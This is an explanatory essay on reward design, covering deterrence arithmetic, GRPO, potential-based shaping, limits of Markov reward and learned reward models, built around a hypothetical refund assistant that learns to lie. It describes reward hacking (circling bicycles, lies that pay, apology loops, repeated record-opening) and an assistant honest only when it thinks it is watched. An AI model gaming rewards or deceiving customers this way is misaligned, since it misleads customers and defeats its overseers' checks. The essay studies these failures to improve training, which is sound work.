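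A plausible interpretation is that the timing and loudness of the noise helped children work out what they were being punished for, which words do better. A child who hears a noise while holding a toy has to guess whether it was for reaching, for holding the toy or for choosing that one, and an early noise narrows the guess. A child who is told that the toy might break doesn't have to guess, even if the explanation comes late. The same ambiguity arises when the refund assistant's training program applies one score to both the thanks and the lie.

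A very harsh punishment may also upset a child so much that the child focuses on the punishment instead of the act. Researchers at the Harvard Preschool tested a related idea on 22 children around four years old. They threatened each child with mild or severe punishment for playing with a particular toy, and predicted that a mild threat would lead the child to think less of the toy. A severe threat is reason enough to stay away, but a child who stays away after a mild threat needs some other reason and may decide that the toy wasn't so good.

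These studies have limits. Parke varied the adult's warmth as well as the punishment's intensity, timing and explanation, so few children experienced any one combination. The test usually came soon after the punishment, in the same room, with the same toys. Touching a toy that an adult has forbidden is hardly a moral wrong, and an observer who only sees a child keep away cannot tell whether the child cares about the adult's property or fears the noise.

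### A penalty large enough to deter

The day-care parents were sure that someone would notice when they came late. Other offenders in Israel ran little risk of being punished. Gneezy and Rustichini report that the fine for not cleaning up after a dog was 360 shekels, almost five times the fine for illegal parking, but that nobody enforced it. According to deterrence theory, which the economist Gary Becker put into mathematical form in 1968, people are deterred by the expected punishment, which depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of getting it.

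The same arithmetic applies to a learning system. Suppose that a trainer rewards short exchanges, so the assistant gains 0.3 whenever its false refund reply ends the complaint early, while an honest reply earns 0. A checker compares some replies with the records and catches one lie in five, with a penalty of 1. Out of five lies, four earn 0.3 each and one earns 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The total is 0.5, so a lie still pays 0.1 on average. The assistant will therefore learn to lie more often, even though every lie that anyone noticed got a penalty. In general, with a gain g, a detection rate q and a penalty P:

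average return from a lie = g − qP

Lying stops paying when P is greater than g/q, which here is 1.5.

| Share of lies that the checker catches | Penalty above which a lie with a gain of 0.3 no longer pays |
|---|---|
| All | 0.3 |
| One in two | 0.6 |
| One in five | 1.5 |
| One in fifty | 15 |

The formula does not include how serious the lie is. Suppose that disclosing a customer's password also gains 0.3, and that an access log reveals every case. A penalty of 0.4 would be enough to deter it. Suppose too that the assistant sometimes gains 0.3 by falsely claiming to have passed on a customer's compliment to the staff, and that the checker catches this one time in fifty. Deterring that harmless fib takes a penalty above 15. A designer who sets penalties only to deter would therefore punish the fib almost forty times as severely as the breach of privacy.

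The trainer could instead divide the gravity of each wrong by its detection rate. If the refund lie has a gravity of 3 and the checker catches one in five, the penalty would be 15, and the average penalty per lie, including undetected ones, would be 3, matching its gravity. This is a reasonable design, but it needs a good estimate of the detection rate, and the trainer hasn't counted the lies that escape the checker. It also fails to deter when the gain exceeds the gravity, and a single penalty of 15 could reflect either a grave wrong or one that is hard to detect.

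Setting every penalty very high would avoid the estimate, but checkers make mistakes. If the checker wrongly flags one honest refund reply in a hundred, a penalty of 15 lowers the average reward for honest replies by 0.15. Refusing to discuss refunds then becomes the better choice, because it earns 0 and the checker never flags it.

Under GRPO, a larger penalty may not deter lying. If one lie appears among seven honest replies that earn 0, it gets an advantage of −2.65 when the checker catches it, however large the penalty. When the checker misses it, the lie earns 0.3, the highest score in the group, and gets +2.65. If the checker catches one lie in five, the average advantage is 0.8 × 2.65 − 0.2 × 2.65, or about +1.59, so the update still encourages lying. The average becomes negative in such a group only if the checker catches more than half of the lies. Real rewards vary more than this,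 which makes the result less exact. Subtracting only the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, restores the penalty threshold of 1.5.

### Limits, costs and rankings

Designers who want to rule out some wrongs, whatever the reward, can do so in several ways. The simplest is a hard constraint, which removes an act from the assistant's options. For example, a program could block any message saying that a refund has gone out unless the record shows one. No reward could then get the message through, just as parents could not pay for extra time if the manager refused to keep children after four. But the program would treat a misreading of the record and a lie alike, and it would block only the falsehoods it recognises. The programmer may have had a reason for the rule, but the assistant would learn only that one reply is unavailable.

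Another approach counts caught lies separately from the reward. The trainer looks for the highest reward that keeps the average count per reply under a limit, commonly by subtracting the count, times a weight, from the reward and raising the weight for as long as the assistant exceeds the limit. In the refund case, the weight has to pass 1.5 before lying lowers the assistant's expected total, and the method finds this deterrent penalty without anyone estimating the detection rate. Economists call this kind of weight a shadow price. Because the limit applies only to caught lies, a limit of one per hundred replies still lets the assistant lie in five replies out of a hundred if the checker catches one lie in five. The separate count shows an engineer that the problem was dishonesty rather than slowness, which a single total can't show, but the learner still receives one number, the reward minus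 the weighted count.

Ranked objectives come closer to how people talk about wrongs. The trainer puts honesty first and compares speed only between equally honest policies. Under this rule, which mathematicians call a lexicographic ordering, a faster reply can never make up for a lie. The detection rate also matters much less, since a lie that the checker catches even one time in fifty still lowers the honesty score. But if refusing to discuss refunds avoids the checker's false alarms, refusal ranks first, however useless it is to the customer.

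Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that a single number can't represent some rankings of this kind. Suppose that honesty can take any value from 0 to 1, and that a reply is either slow or fast. At each level of honesty, a fast reply must score higher than a slow one, and both must score lower than any reply at a higher level of honesty. So each level needs its own stretch of the number line, separate from all the others. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, but there are more levels of honesty than fractions, so the stretches can't all fit. The argument depends on infinitely fine differences in honesty. If the trainer measures honesty in whole points and speed on a scale from 0 to 1, twice the honesty plus the speed always gives the right order. In practice, a large enough weight on honesty often produces the same order as the ranking.

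Unlike a fine, a ranking expresses a priority. But it doesn't include a reason for that priority, and an assistant could follow it perfectly without caring about the customer.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Vamplew and colleagues were replying to "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, which argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. Its example was a system that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, the system might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even set up a company. Silver and colleagues meant a scalar reward. They held that one number can represent a weighted mixture of objectives, and that methods designed for several objectives solve a special case and seldom carry over to other problems.

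Vamplew and colleagues reply that a system built for lists of numbers can also handle a single number, which is a list with one entry, but a system built for single numbers can't handle longer lists. They propose vector rewards, which keep a separate score for each objective, and object that a weighted sum misses some reasonable compromises. Suppose one policy scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. For any weights that add up to one, at least one of the extreme policies gets 0.5 or more, while the compromise gets 0.4. But a shop that cares most about its worst score would prefer the compromise. The example is weaker if the shop can alternate between the extremes, which gives an average of 0.5 on both, though some customers would still get fast, wrong answers.

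The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward could produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language. They also accept that a system trained on one number might develop several objectives internally, as evolution has produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. But they think building the objectives in is more practical, and safer, because a system that maximises one total may do harmful things that raise it. Their examples include household energy traders that submit bluff bids because bluffing is profitable.

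They also claim that vector rewards help people diagnose what went wrong. A system with one objective can report only the situation it perceived and that its act had the highest expected reward. A system with several objectives can report which trade-off it made and what it would have done under another. After the refund lie, the assistant might report that ending the exchange quickly outweighed accuracy. This is much closer to what the customer would resent than a score of −10, because she too would complain that the assistant put its own convenience before her right to the truth.

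But the trade-off usually comes from the designer's weights, so the report may describe the shop's priorities better than any attitude of the assistant's. It also covers only the objectives that somebody chose to score. If those are accuracy and speed, the misreading and the lie both get a low accuracy score, and the vector shows which standard was broken but not whether the assistant misread or lied. The designer could add a component for deceit, but the checker would need the same evidence to score it as is needed to separate the two replies with a single reward.

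## A simulated bicycle and the theory of reward shaping

A refund reply is a single act, but many tasks take hundreds of steps, and a reward that comes only at the end does little to help a learner find the step where it went wrong. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used it in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* to teach a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright while steering it to a goal a kilometre away.

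At first, the program steers almost at random and will practically never cover a kilometre in the right direction, so it would hardly ever receive a reward for arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes their report that the bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

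Suppose the program earned one point for each metre the bicycle moved closer to the goal and lost none when it moved away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and 60 metres further away on the other, so the program earns about 60 points per lap. After 17 laps, it has earned more than it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

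A positive reward cycle is a series of acts that ends in the state where it began and earns a positive total reward, so the learner can repeat it for as long as the attempt lasts. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the bicycle to reach its destination, and a human pupil would probably have understood the rewards for progress as a sign of that. The program received only the reward values, and circling was a good way to increase their total.

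### Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem

The circling would stop paying if the program lost a point for each metre that it gave back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, for instance a higher number the closer the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is then:

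F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The symbol γ stands for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best. To see why, add up the extra rewards that a learner collects as it passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each with its discount:

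[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The two terms with Φ(s₂) and every later pair cancel in the same way. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a last term that discounting shrinks to nothing, or that is zero if the attempt ends in a state with a potential of zero. The learner's actions do not affect the starting state s₀, so the extra rewards change the total for every possible route by the same amount and do not change which route is best.

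Klassen gives a different proof of the theorem, using an equation that relates the value of each state to the value of the next, and notes that the result holds for every policy. If V(s) is a policy's expected total reward from state s onwards, its total with shaping is V(s) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore leaves a nearly optimal policy just as close to optimal.

A learner moves along four positions in a row, numbered 0 to 3. It starts at 0 and moves one position forward or back at each step. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching position 3, where the attempt ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal, so the four positions have potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0. The first step forward adds 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2 to the reward, and a step back from position 1 to 0 subtracts 0.7. The table compares this with a flat bonus of +1 for each step forward.

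| Route | Total without extra rewards | Total with +1 for each step forward | Total with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| One step forward, one back, then to the goal | 0.66 | 3.85 | 3.66 |
| Back and forth between 0 and 1 for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 3.00 |

The potential-based rewards add exactly 3 to every route, even the endless one. The flat bonus reverses the order of the routes, so the learner gets the most reward by never arriving.

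Without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024), just as a hill walker who returns to her starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended. The bicycle was rewarded for moving toward its goal but not penalized for moving away.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, any other change to the rewards can make the wrong policy best, unless the designer knows more about the task. Other kinds of bonus are sometimes harmless. If reaching position 3 earned 5 instead of 1, the flat bonus would leave the straight route best. But a large prize does not always prevent the problem. In one of Klassen's examples, every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, and there is no discounting. A step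 forward therefore earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the learner can always gain 1 by looping again before finishing, and it never maximizes its total by finishing.

### Finding the faulty step

Shaping with a potential can still greatly affect how fast a learner improves. The ideal potential for a state is the total that the best policy could earn from there, which in the row of four is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for positions 0 to 2. With that potential, every step forward earns exactly 0 and every step back immediately earns −0.17 or −0.19, so a learner that considered only its next reward would go straight to the goal.

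A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so she has to estimate them. In an experiment by Ng and colleagues, a learner had to cross a grid between opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. The researchers estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, used minus that number as the potential, and also tried half that potential. Klassen concludes that the idea of a potential helps designers find useful extra rewards in practice.

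Several learning methods keep a running estimate of what each act is worth in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that lacks those rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The extra rewards therefore work like a first guess about which states are promising. In the policy-gradient rule, when each act's update uses only the rewards that follow it, the potential takes the place of the baseline.

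A first guess can still put a penalty in the right place. Suppose that eight out of ten refunds have gone out by the time customers ask. The assistant can open the record and answer correctly, or guess that the refund has gone out. At the end, it gets 1 for a true reply and 0 for a false one, with no discounting. The designer sets the potential to 1 before the assistant chooses, leaves it at 1 if the assistant opens the record, and lowers it to 0.8 if it decides to guess. The assistant then loses 0.2 as soon as it decides to guess, even if the guess turns out to be right. Afterwards, it gets 0.2 for a right guess and loses 0.8 for a wrong one.

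The 0.2 measures how bad it was to guess, and the rest measures how the guess turned out. A shaped reward could likewise give Scanlon's two reckless drivers the same penalty for their driving, and give the one who killed the child a further penalty.

A more detailed state would locate the fault more precisely. If the potential also depended on what the assistant understood the record to show, it would drop when the assistant misread the record. If the assistant read the record correctly and lied, the potential would drop at the reply. The three faults behind the false answer would then each receive a penalty at a different step. This is the best case for shaping as a form of criticism, and it goes well beyond what the size of a single penalty can do. Developers who score individual steps of a language model's reasoning have a similar aim.

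However, the designer needs the same evidence about the assistant's reading as she would need to write three separate penalties. Knowing the step where something went wrong also doesn't explain why it went wrong. An assistant that reads the record correctly and then garbles its reply by accident would get its penalty at the same step as the liar. An assistant that chose to guess would lose 0.2 whether it knew it was taking a risk or never thought about it. The split also helps only a learner that uses its rewards step by step. If a program adds them up and gives GRPO one total per attempt, the total for every attempt at the same question shifts by the same constant, and subtracting the group's average removes that constant.

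Extra rewards that follow the theorem's formula can speed up learning and help to locate an error, but they don't change how the original reward ranks policies. If lying ranked above honesty before the shaping, it still does afterwards. Extra rewards of any other form can change the ranking, but then the designer may have set a different task without noticing. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for opening the refund record, intended to encourage care, could teach the assistant to open the same record over and over.

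Apologies show both sides of the dilemma. If a designer gives the assistant +1 whenever it apologises for an error, and no penalty for the error, the assistant can keep gaining reward by making mistakes and apologising for them. She could instead reward changes in a potential that drops by 1 when the assistant wrongs a customer and rises by 1 when it apologises. The cycle then earns nothing, but an assistant that lies and apologises gets the same total shaping reward as one that never lied. If the designer thinks a wrong still matters after an apology, she has to build that into the original reward.

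The designer may also change the ranking on purpose. If she thinks a lie is bad even when no customer suffers from it, she can add a penalty for any lie, and the assistant may then learn to be honest even when honesty costs the shop money. But another designer could have added the same penalty because lies risk lawsuits.

### Conduct that no reward function can single out

The shaping theorem takes the original reward as the definition of the task, so it does not address whether a designer who knows what conduct she wants can always find a reward function for it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's formulation of the reward hypothesis implies that she can, because it covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

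*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the hypothesis through a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learner that maximises reward, and she can communicate it only by choosing a reward function. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, all of which should earn more than any other policy. It may also be a ranking of policies, say from excellent through tolerable to disastrous, or a ranking of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that can occur. For example, Alice might prefer that Bob reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, get to a halfway point in under twenty.

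Alice must choose a Markov reward function, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state, the act and perhaps the next state, not on what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three forms includes tasks that no such function can express. They mention that a task described in ordinary language might be even harder to convey, because words and rewards work at different levels of abstraction, but their proofs do not depend on vague language. In a grid, for example, no Markov reward function makes the four policies of always moving in one direction better than all the others.

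One case that takes only a few lines to prove is set in a day-care centre like those in Haifa. Suppose a learning program keeps the centre's accounts. Every afternoon a parent comes late, and every morning the centre opens late, whatever the program decides. Each time, the program can either charge the late side or excuse it, and charging the centre means compensating the parents. The owner wants the program to act the same way in both situations, but she does not mind whether it is strict or lenient.

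Let the afternoon reward be a₁ for charging and a₂ for excusing, and the morning reward be m₁ for charging and m₂ for excusing. Afternoons and mornings alternate forever, so a policy that earns a in the afternoon and m in the morning has a total value of (a + γm) / (1 − γ²). The table omits the divisor because it is the same for all four policies.

| Policy | Parent late | Centre late | Value before division |
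|---|---|---|---|
| Strict with both | Charge | Charge | a₁ + γm₁ |
| Lenient with both | Excuse | Excuse | a₂ + γm₂ |
| Strict only with parents | Charge | Excuse | a₁ + γm₂ |
| Strict only with itself | Excuse | Charge | a₂ + γm₁ |

The values of the two consistent policies add up to a₁ + a₂ + γm₁ + γm₂, and so do the values of the two inconsistent ones. If both consistent policies were worth more than both inconsistent ones, the first sum would have to be larger. So no choice of the four rewards and the discount factor gives the owner what she wants. Abel and colleagues consider the opposite demand, that the learner choose a different act in each of the two states, and find that no reward function can express that either.

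The failure occurs because each act gets its own reward, whereas the owner cares about how the two acts fit together. Many moral criticisms also concern the relation between acts. The requirement to treat like cases alike applies to pairs of decisions, and breaking a promise is wrong because of what the speaker said earlier. The program that charges parents for lateness and excuses its own is hypocritical, although there is nothing wrong with charging late parents, and an excuse for opening late may be reasonable.

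Suppose that the owner objects only to hypocrisy and accepts the other three policies, including the generous one that is strict only with itself. Rewards can put the hypocrite last, but only by penalising strictness with parents in general, not hypocrisy itself. For the hypocrite to earn less than the program that is strict with both, m₁ must be greater than m₂. For it to earn less than the program that is lenient with both, a₂ must be greater than a₁. Every fee charged to a parent must therefore earn less than an excuse would have, even when the centre also pays for its own lateness, and the generous program must earn the most. If the owner wants the three acceptable policies to earn exactly the same, then by the sums in the table the hypocrite earns the same too.

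Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are. In each of many settings, mostly small environments with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many had a suitable reward function. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Nobody would ask for a random set of policies, so these shares are weak evidence about real tasks. More usefully, the paper gives an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function for a finite environment or shows that none exists.

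Some demands also have a suitable reward function in each of two environments, but no single function works in both. Alice therefore needs to know which environment Bob will be in before she can choose the rewards. An employee who hears "don't hold customers to a rule that you break yourself" could follow it in either environment.

### Adding a memory

A good reply to the day-care proof is for the owner to include the program's decision from the previous afternoon in the morning state. She can then give −1 for excusing the centre on the morning after it charged a parent, and 0 for everything else. The three acceptable policies all earn 0, and the hypocritical one earns less. The obstacle came from the narrow definition of a state, and a reward function that takes earlier decisions into account can penalise hypocrisy directly.

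Abel and colleagues did not dispute that rewards can depend on history, but they doubted that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning in general, because the number of possible histories grows so fast. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can produce more than a million different histories. But a designer who knows which earlier decision matters, as the day-care owner does, can record only that one.

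Language models often have such a memory already. The input to a checker that scores a whole conversation includes everything the assistant said earlier, so the checker can penalise an answer that contradicts an earlier one. But trainers usually score each conversation separately. If the assistant applies a strict refund rule to one customer and waives it for another in the same position, each conversation may look acceptable on its own. Unless the checker is given both, the proof about the day-care centre applies again, with the two conversations in place of the afternoon and the morning.

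Basing the reward on the history of what happened doesn't fix another failure that Abel and colleagues describe. If two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that never comes up, they earn identical rewards, so no reward function can rank one above the other. For example, an assistant that tells the truth only because it always suspects a manager is reading earns the same reward as an honest assistant, even though the two would act differently if they thought nobody was watching. People readily criticise someone for what he would have done, such as a friend who was loyal only because he never got a good offer. A trainer who wants to penalise the assistant's disposition has to create a situation where it would show.

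### What the hypothesis requires

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles on which history occurs. Policies that produce the same histories count as equally good, so the preferences cannot depend on states that never occur. Under these assumptions, a Markov reward function can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

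Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness requires a judgement about any two options, even if only that they are equally good. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that, for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

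If preferences satisfy these four conditions, a single number u can measure the worth of each history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward can then be the change in u each time something new happens. When these changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel, as they did with the shaping rewards, and leave the worth of the whole history. But computing this reward may require remembering everything that went before.

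The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. If the same first step precedes two different histories, it may weaken the preference between them by a fixed factor that depends on the step, but it must not affect that preference in any other way. The day-care owner's preferences violate this axiom because her preference about the second step reverses depending on the first. If the program has charged a parent, she prefers that it charge the centre, and if it has excused a parent, she prefers that it excuse the centre.

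Several ordinary moral ideas conflict with the other axioms. Someone who cares about speed but would not accept even the smallest chance of a lie for any gain in speed violates continuity. A limit on the average number of lies violates independence. A policy that exceeds the limit may rank below another, but mixing both with the same third policy can bring the first under the limit and reverse the ranking. Separate scores for each objective can represent more goals than a single total, but Bowling and colleagues note that representing those extra goals always means giving up at least one axiom.

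Completeness raises the most general doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes that some philosophers regard values such as happiness and justice as impossible to compare, and that a reward function leaves no room for that view. Anyone who assigns penalties for lying to a customer and for disclosing her password has to decide which is worse, or that they are equally bad, whereas a critic can blame the assistant for both without comparing them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not want to abandon rewards, but they urge researchers to know what the axioms exclude and to be open to other languages for describing goals.

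Bowling and colleagues proved, however, that if a designer's preferences satisfy all five axioms and the discounting is fixed, her reward function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Two shop owners might rank every possible history of their assistant's conversations, and every gamble between those histories, in the same order, one because a lie wrongs the customer and the other because customers who discover a lie take their money elsewhere. With the same discounting, their reward functions could differ only in scale, so nothing in a function would show which owner wrote it.

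In practice, the two owners would probably disagree about some histories, such as one where a lie never comes to light. Their reward functions would then differ, and someone comparing them might work out what each owner cared about. But the functions would differ only because the owners wanted different conduct in that case. Abel and colleagues judge a reward function by whether it ranks policies or outcomes correctly, and leave to future work whether reward can also produce the right kind of cognition. Their theorems and Bowling's show which conduct a designer can specify with a scalar reward, and her reasons affect the reward function only if they change the conduct she wants.

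## Learned reward models and graders that write reasons

The two shop owners knew their preferences well enough to write a reward function. Designers of chat assistants rarely do, because no formula covers every good answer to every question. Instead, they ask raters to pick the better of two replies, and they train a second network, called the reward model, to predict those choices. The score this model gives a reply becomes the reward in the update.

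### Fitting scores to choices

The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives every reply a score u. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is then:

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))]

For each pair, the training program computes a loss, −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. Reducing the loss raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's, and it moves both further when P was low.

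The second form of the equation depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, a gap of 1 predicts that 73 per cent choose the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of 2 predicts 88 per cent. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these predictions, so the scale has no natural zero. A rater's choice between a polite lie and a rude one helps the network rank them, but it does not show that both were wrong.

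The gap between two replies' rewards measures how much raters agree, not how bad the worse reply was. If 99 raters in 100 prefer a reply without spelling mistakes to the same reply with them, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. If 80 in 100 prefer an honest refund reply to a reassuring false one, the gap is about 1.4. The reward model then penalises bad spelling more than three times as heavily as the lie.

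*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a thin concept and argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and from thick concepts such as honesty. A model of their choices alone is therefore unlikely to generalize to new cases in ways they would endorse.

### Raters with different reasons

Raters can also make opposite choices for reasons that the reward model never receives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. In its example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but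 badly harms the students who needed to know about it.

They proved that reward models fitted in the usual way rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Suppose 40 per cent of raters judge replies about a refund by truth and rank the honest reply first, a refusal second and the false reply last. The other 60 per cent judge by warmth and rank the false reply first, the honest one second and the refusal last.

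| Reply | Share preferring it to the honest reply | Share preferring it to the false reply | Share preferring it to the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but curt | – | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| False but warm | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |

Most raters prefer the false reply to the honest one, but the honest reply gets the highest score. If raters had compared only those two, the false reply would have scored higher. The order depends on which other replies were compared, which is unrelated to a customer's right to the truth.

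Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public collection of comparisons to test the effect of hidden context. Some raters had looked for the more helpful and honest reply, and others for the less harmful one. The researchers fitted reward models to these choices, then had the models score pairs of replies to prompts that try to trick a chatbot into helping with something dangerous. The model fitted only to choices about helpfulness scored the dangerous reply higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, the one fitted to choices about harm in 3.7 per cent, and the one fitted to both in 25.1 per cent.

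They also built reward models that output a range of scores for each reply instead of one. The range was wider where the two groups of raters tended to disagree, although the network had no information about which group had made each choice. Using the low end of the range as the score cut the rate of dangerous preferences to 13.4 per cent in one version. A developer can tell from the width of the range that raters disagreed, but not what they disagreed about.

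### Adding up a rubric

A designer who wants to keep the criteria separate can write a rubric that lists requirements with a weight for each, and have a language model judge every reply against it. For example, a rubric might give truthfulness and courtesy equal weight.

| Reply | Truthfulness | Courtesy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and mostly false | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Accurate and rude | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

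The judge has found opposite faults, but the learner gets 0.6 in both cases. This can still happen when the criteria have unequal weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If truth is essential, courtesy important and brevity optional, a courteous, brief lie and a rude, rambling truth both earn 1.0 out of a possible 2.0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model can exploit this kind of scoring by meeting easy criteria to make up for missing a critical one.

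Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would avoid such ties, because each combination of faults would have its own total. A score of 3 could then only mean a false, courteous and brief reply, but the update rule would still treat it as a quantity. Another fix is to make some criteria mandatory. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, gives a dimension of the rubric a penalty score if the agent breaks any strict rule in it. This stops courtesy from offsetting a lie within that dimension, but that dimension's score still goes into a weighted average with the others.

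Rubrics improve training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 35.9 per cent when trained with rubric rewards, compared with 23.9 per cent when trained with a judge's rating of each answer from 1 to 10. Their most successful version showed the judge the whole rubric and let it choose one overall rating, which doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

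Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *CoCA* that in about half of the replies a model wrote during training (54.6 per cent in medicine and 50.4 per cent in science), the overall advantage had the opposite sign to the credit for at least one criterion. The update therefore encouraged some conduct the judge had marked down or discouraged some it had approved.

Their method, CoCA, keeps the criteria separate for longer. Suppose the assistant writes eight refund replies, four polite and false and four rude and true. Every reply meets one of two equally weighted criteria, so every reward is 0.5, every advantage is zero and ordinary training changes nothing. CoCA gives each polite, false reply a credit of −0.25 for truth and +0.25 for courtesy, then spreads each credit unevenly over the reply's tokens. It finds the tokens relevant to a criterion by running the model with and without that criterion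 in its input and measuring how much the predictions change at each position. Suppose one of these replies has ten tokens, two of which thank the customer and two of which claim that the refund went out. If each criterion gives its two relevant tokens a weight of 3 and the other eight a weight of 0.5, each token of the claim gets −0.625, each token of the thanks gets +0.625 and the rest get zero.

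This largely solves the problem of a single score that penalises the thanks along with the lie. Across seven benchmarks in medicine and science, CoCA averaged 64.5 per cent, compared with 60.3 for ordinary rubric training and 55.3 for the model before training. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens, the average fell to 53.1, so the benefit came from assigning credit to the right tokens. The learner still gets numbers, now one for each token, and they would be the same if the claim had come from a misreading instead of a lie.

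Zhu and colleagues also tested a more direct use of the rubric's words, training the model to predict without the rubric what it would have predicted with it. The average score fell from 55.3 to 50.4 per cent. They explain that this training never takes account of whether the reply met the criteria. In these experiments, training on the general standard without a verdict on the particular reply made the model perform worse.

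### Scores for single steps

Other reward models score each step of a piece of reasoning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a mathematics experiment in which Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a solution, then trained a network to predict their judgements. A network that learns only from final answers gets credit for approving a solution that was right by luck. According to the review, training on steps improved performance by about 8 per cent.

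A model of this kind, known as a process reward model, shows where a solution went wrong. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed to show how it went wrong as well. The network first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error, such as bad arithmetic, or a consistency error, such as a contradiction of an earlier step. It then uses these predictions to give the step a single score. Detecting errors before scoring helped, but distinguishing the two kinds added little. On a test of how well such models detect subtle errors, the network scored 67.7, compared with 67.3 when the two kinds were merged and 64.9 without the separate detection stage.

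In the refund case, a network that checked each step for consistency could locate a misreading at the step where the assistant interprets the record, and a lie at the reply that contradicts a correct interpretation. The search program receives only the network's scores, which it uses to choose which steps to build on. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) drops the type of error even earlier. It records the type while making the training data, but leaves it out of the network's input and trains the network to give each step one of two labels.

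Rewards that distinguish between faults can still change what a learner does. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) compared rewards based on overall preferences with separate numerical rewards for particular kinds of error in particular places. Training on overall preferences greatly reduced factual errors but left the model's output more irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent than before. Training on the separate rewards did better on every type of error.

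### Graders that explain their scores

*PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a process reward model that writes a rationale for each step before labeling the step correct or incorrect. The paper also trains its own grader of this type for systems that look up documents. This grader checks both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved passages support it. A grader like this could write that the record shows no refund and that the assistant had read the record correctly.

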